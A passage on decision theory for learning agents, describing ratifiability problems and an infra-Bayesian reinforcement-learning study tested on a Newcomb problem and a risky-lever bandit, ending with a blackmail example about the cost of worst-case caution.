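Some learners of this kind never settle on a policy. When Death predicts which of two cities a man will go to, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't do that, so its preferred city keeps changing. Bell and colleagues mention learners that estimate the value of whole policies, which would avoid these problems in principle, but leave open how practical that would be.

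In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent that does compare whole policies. Where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by how it would do under the worst of them. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still includes their value in its calculation as a constant, so that its later choices agree with its earlier plans.

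They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a fallible predictor. Taking only the opaque box is the best policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and taking both is best below that. The agent found the best policy at every level of accuracy they tried. But they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that a working program can select the right policy from a correct description of the problem.

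A second experiment tested what happens when the prior is wrong. The agents repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, that lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that gave them a probability of only 1% kept pulling the dangerous lever and had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The rate was 4% both for the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and for the infra-Bayesian agent, which prepared for the worst instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

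When only 1% of worlds were risky, that caution made the infra-Bayesian agent fall short of the best possible result by a median of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. If Nora were similarly cautious and judged each policy by its worst case, she would always pay, because that can't cost her more than $12,000. A selective blackmailer would then write to her every month.
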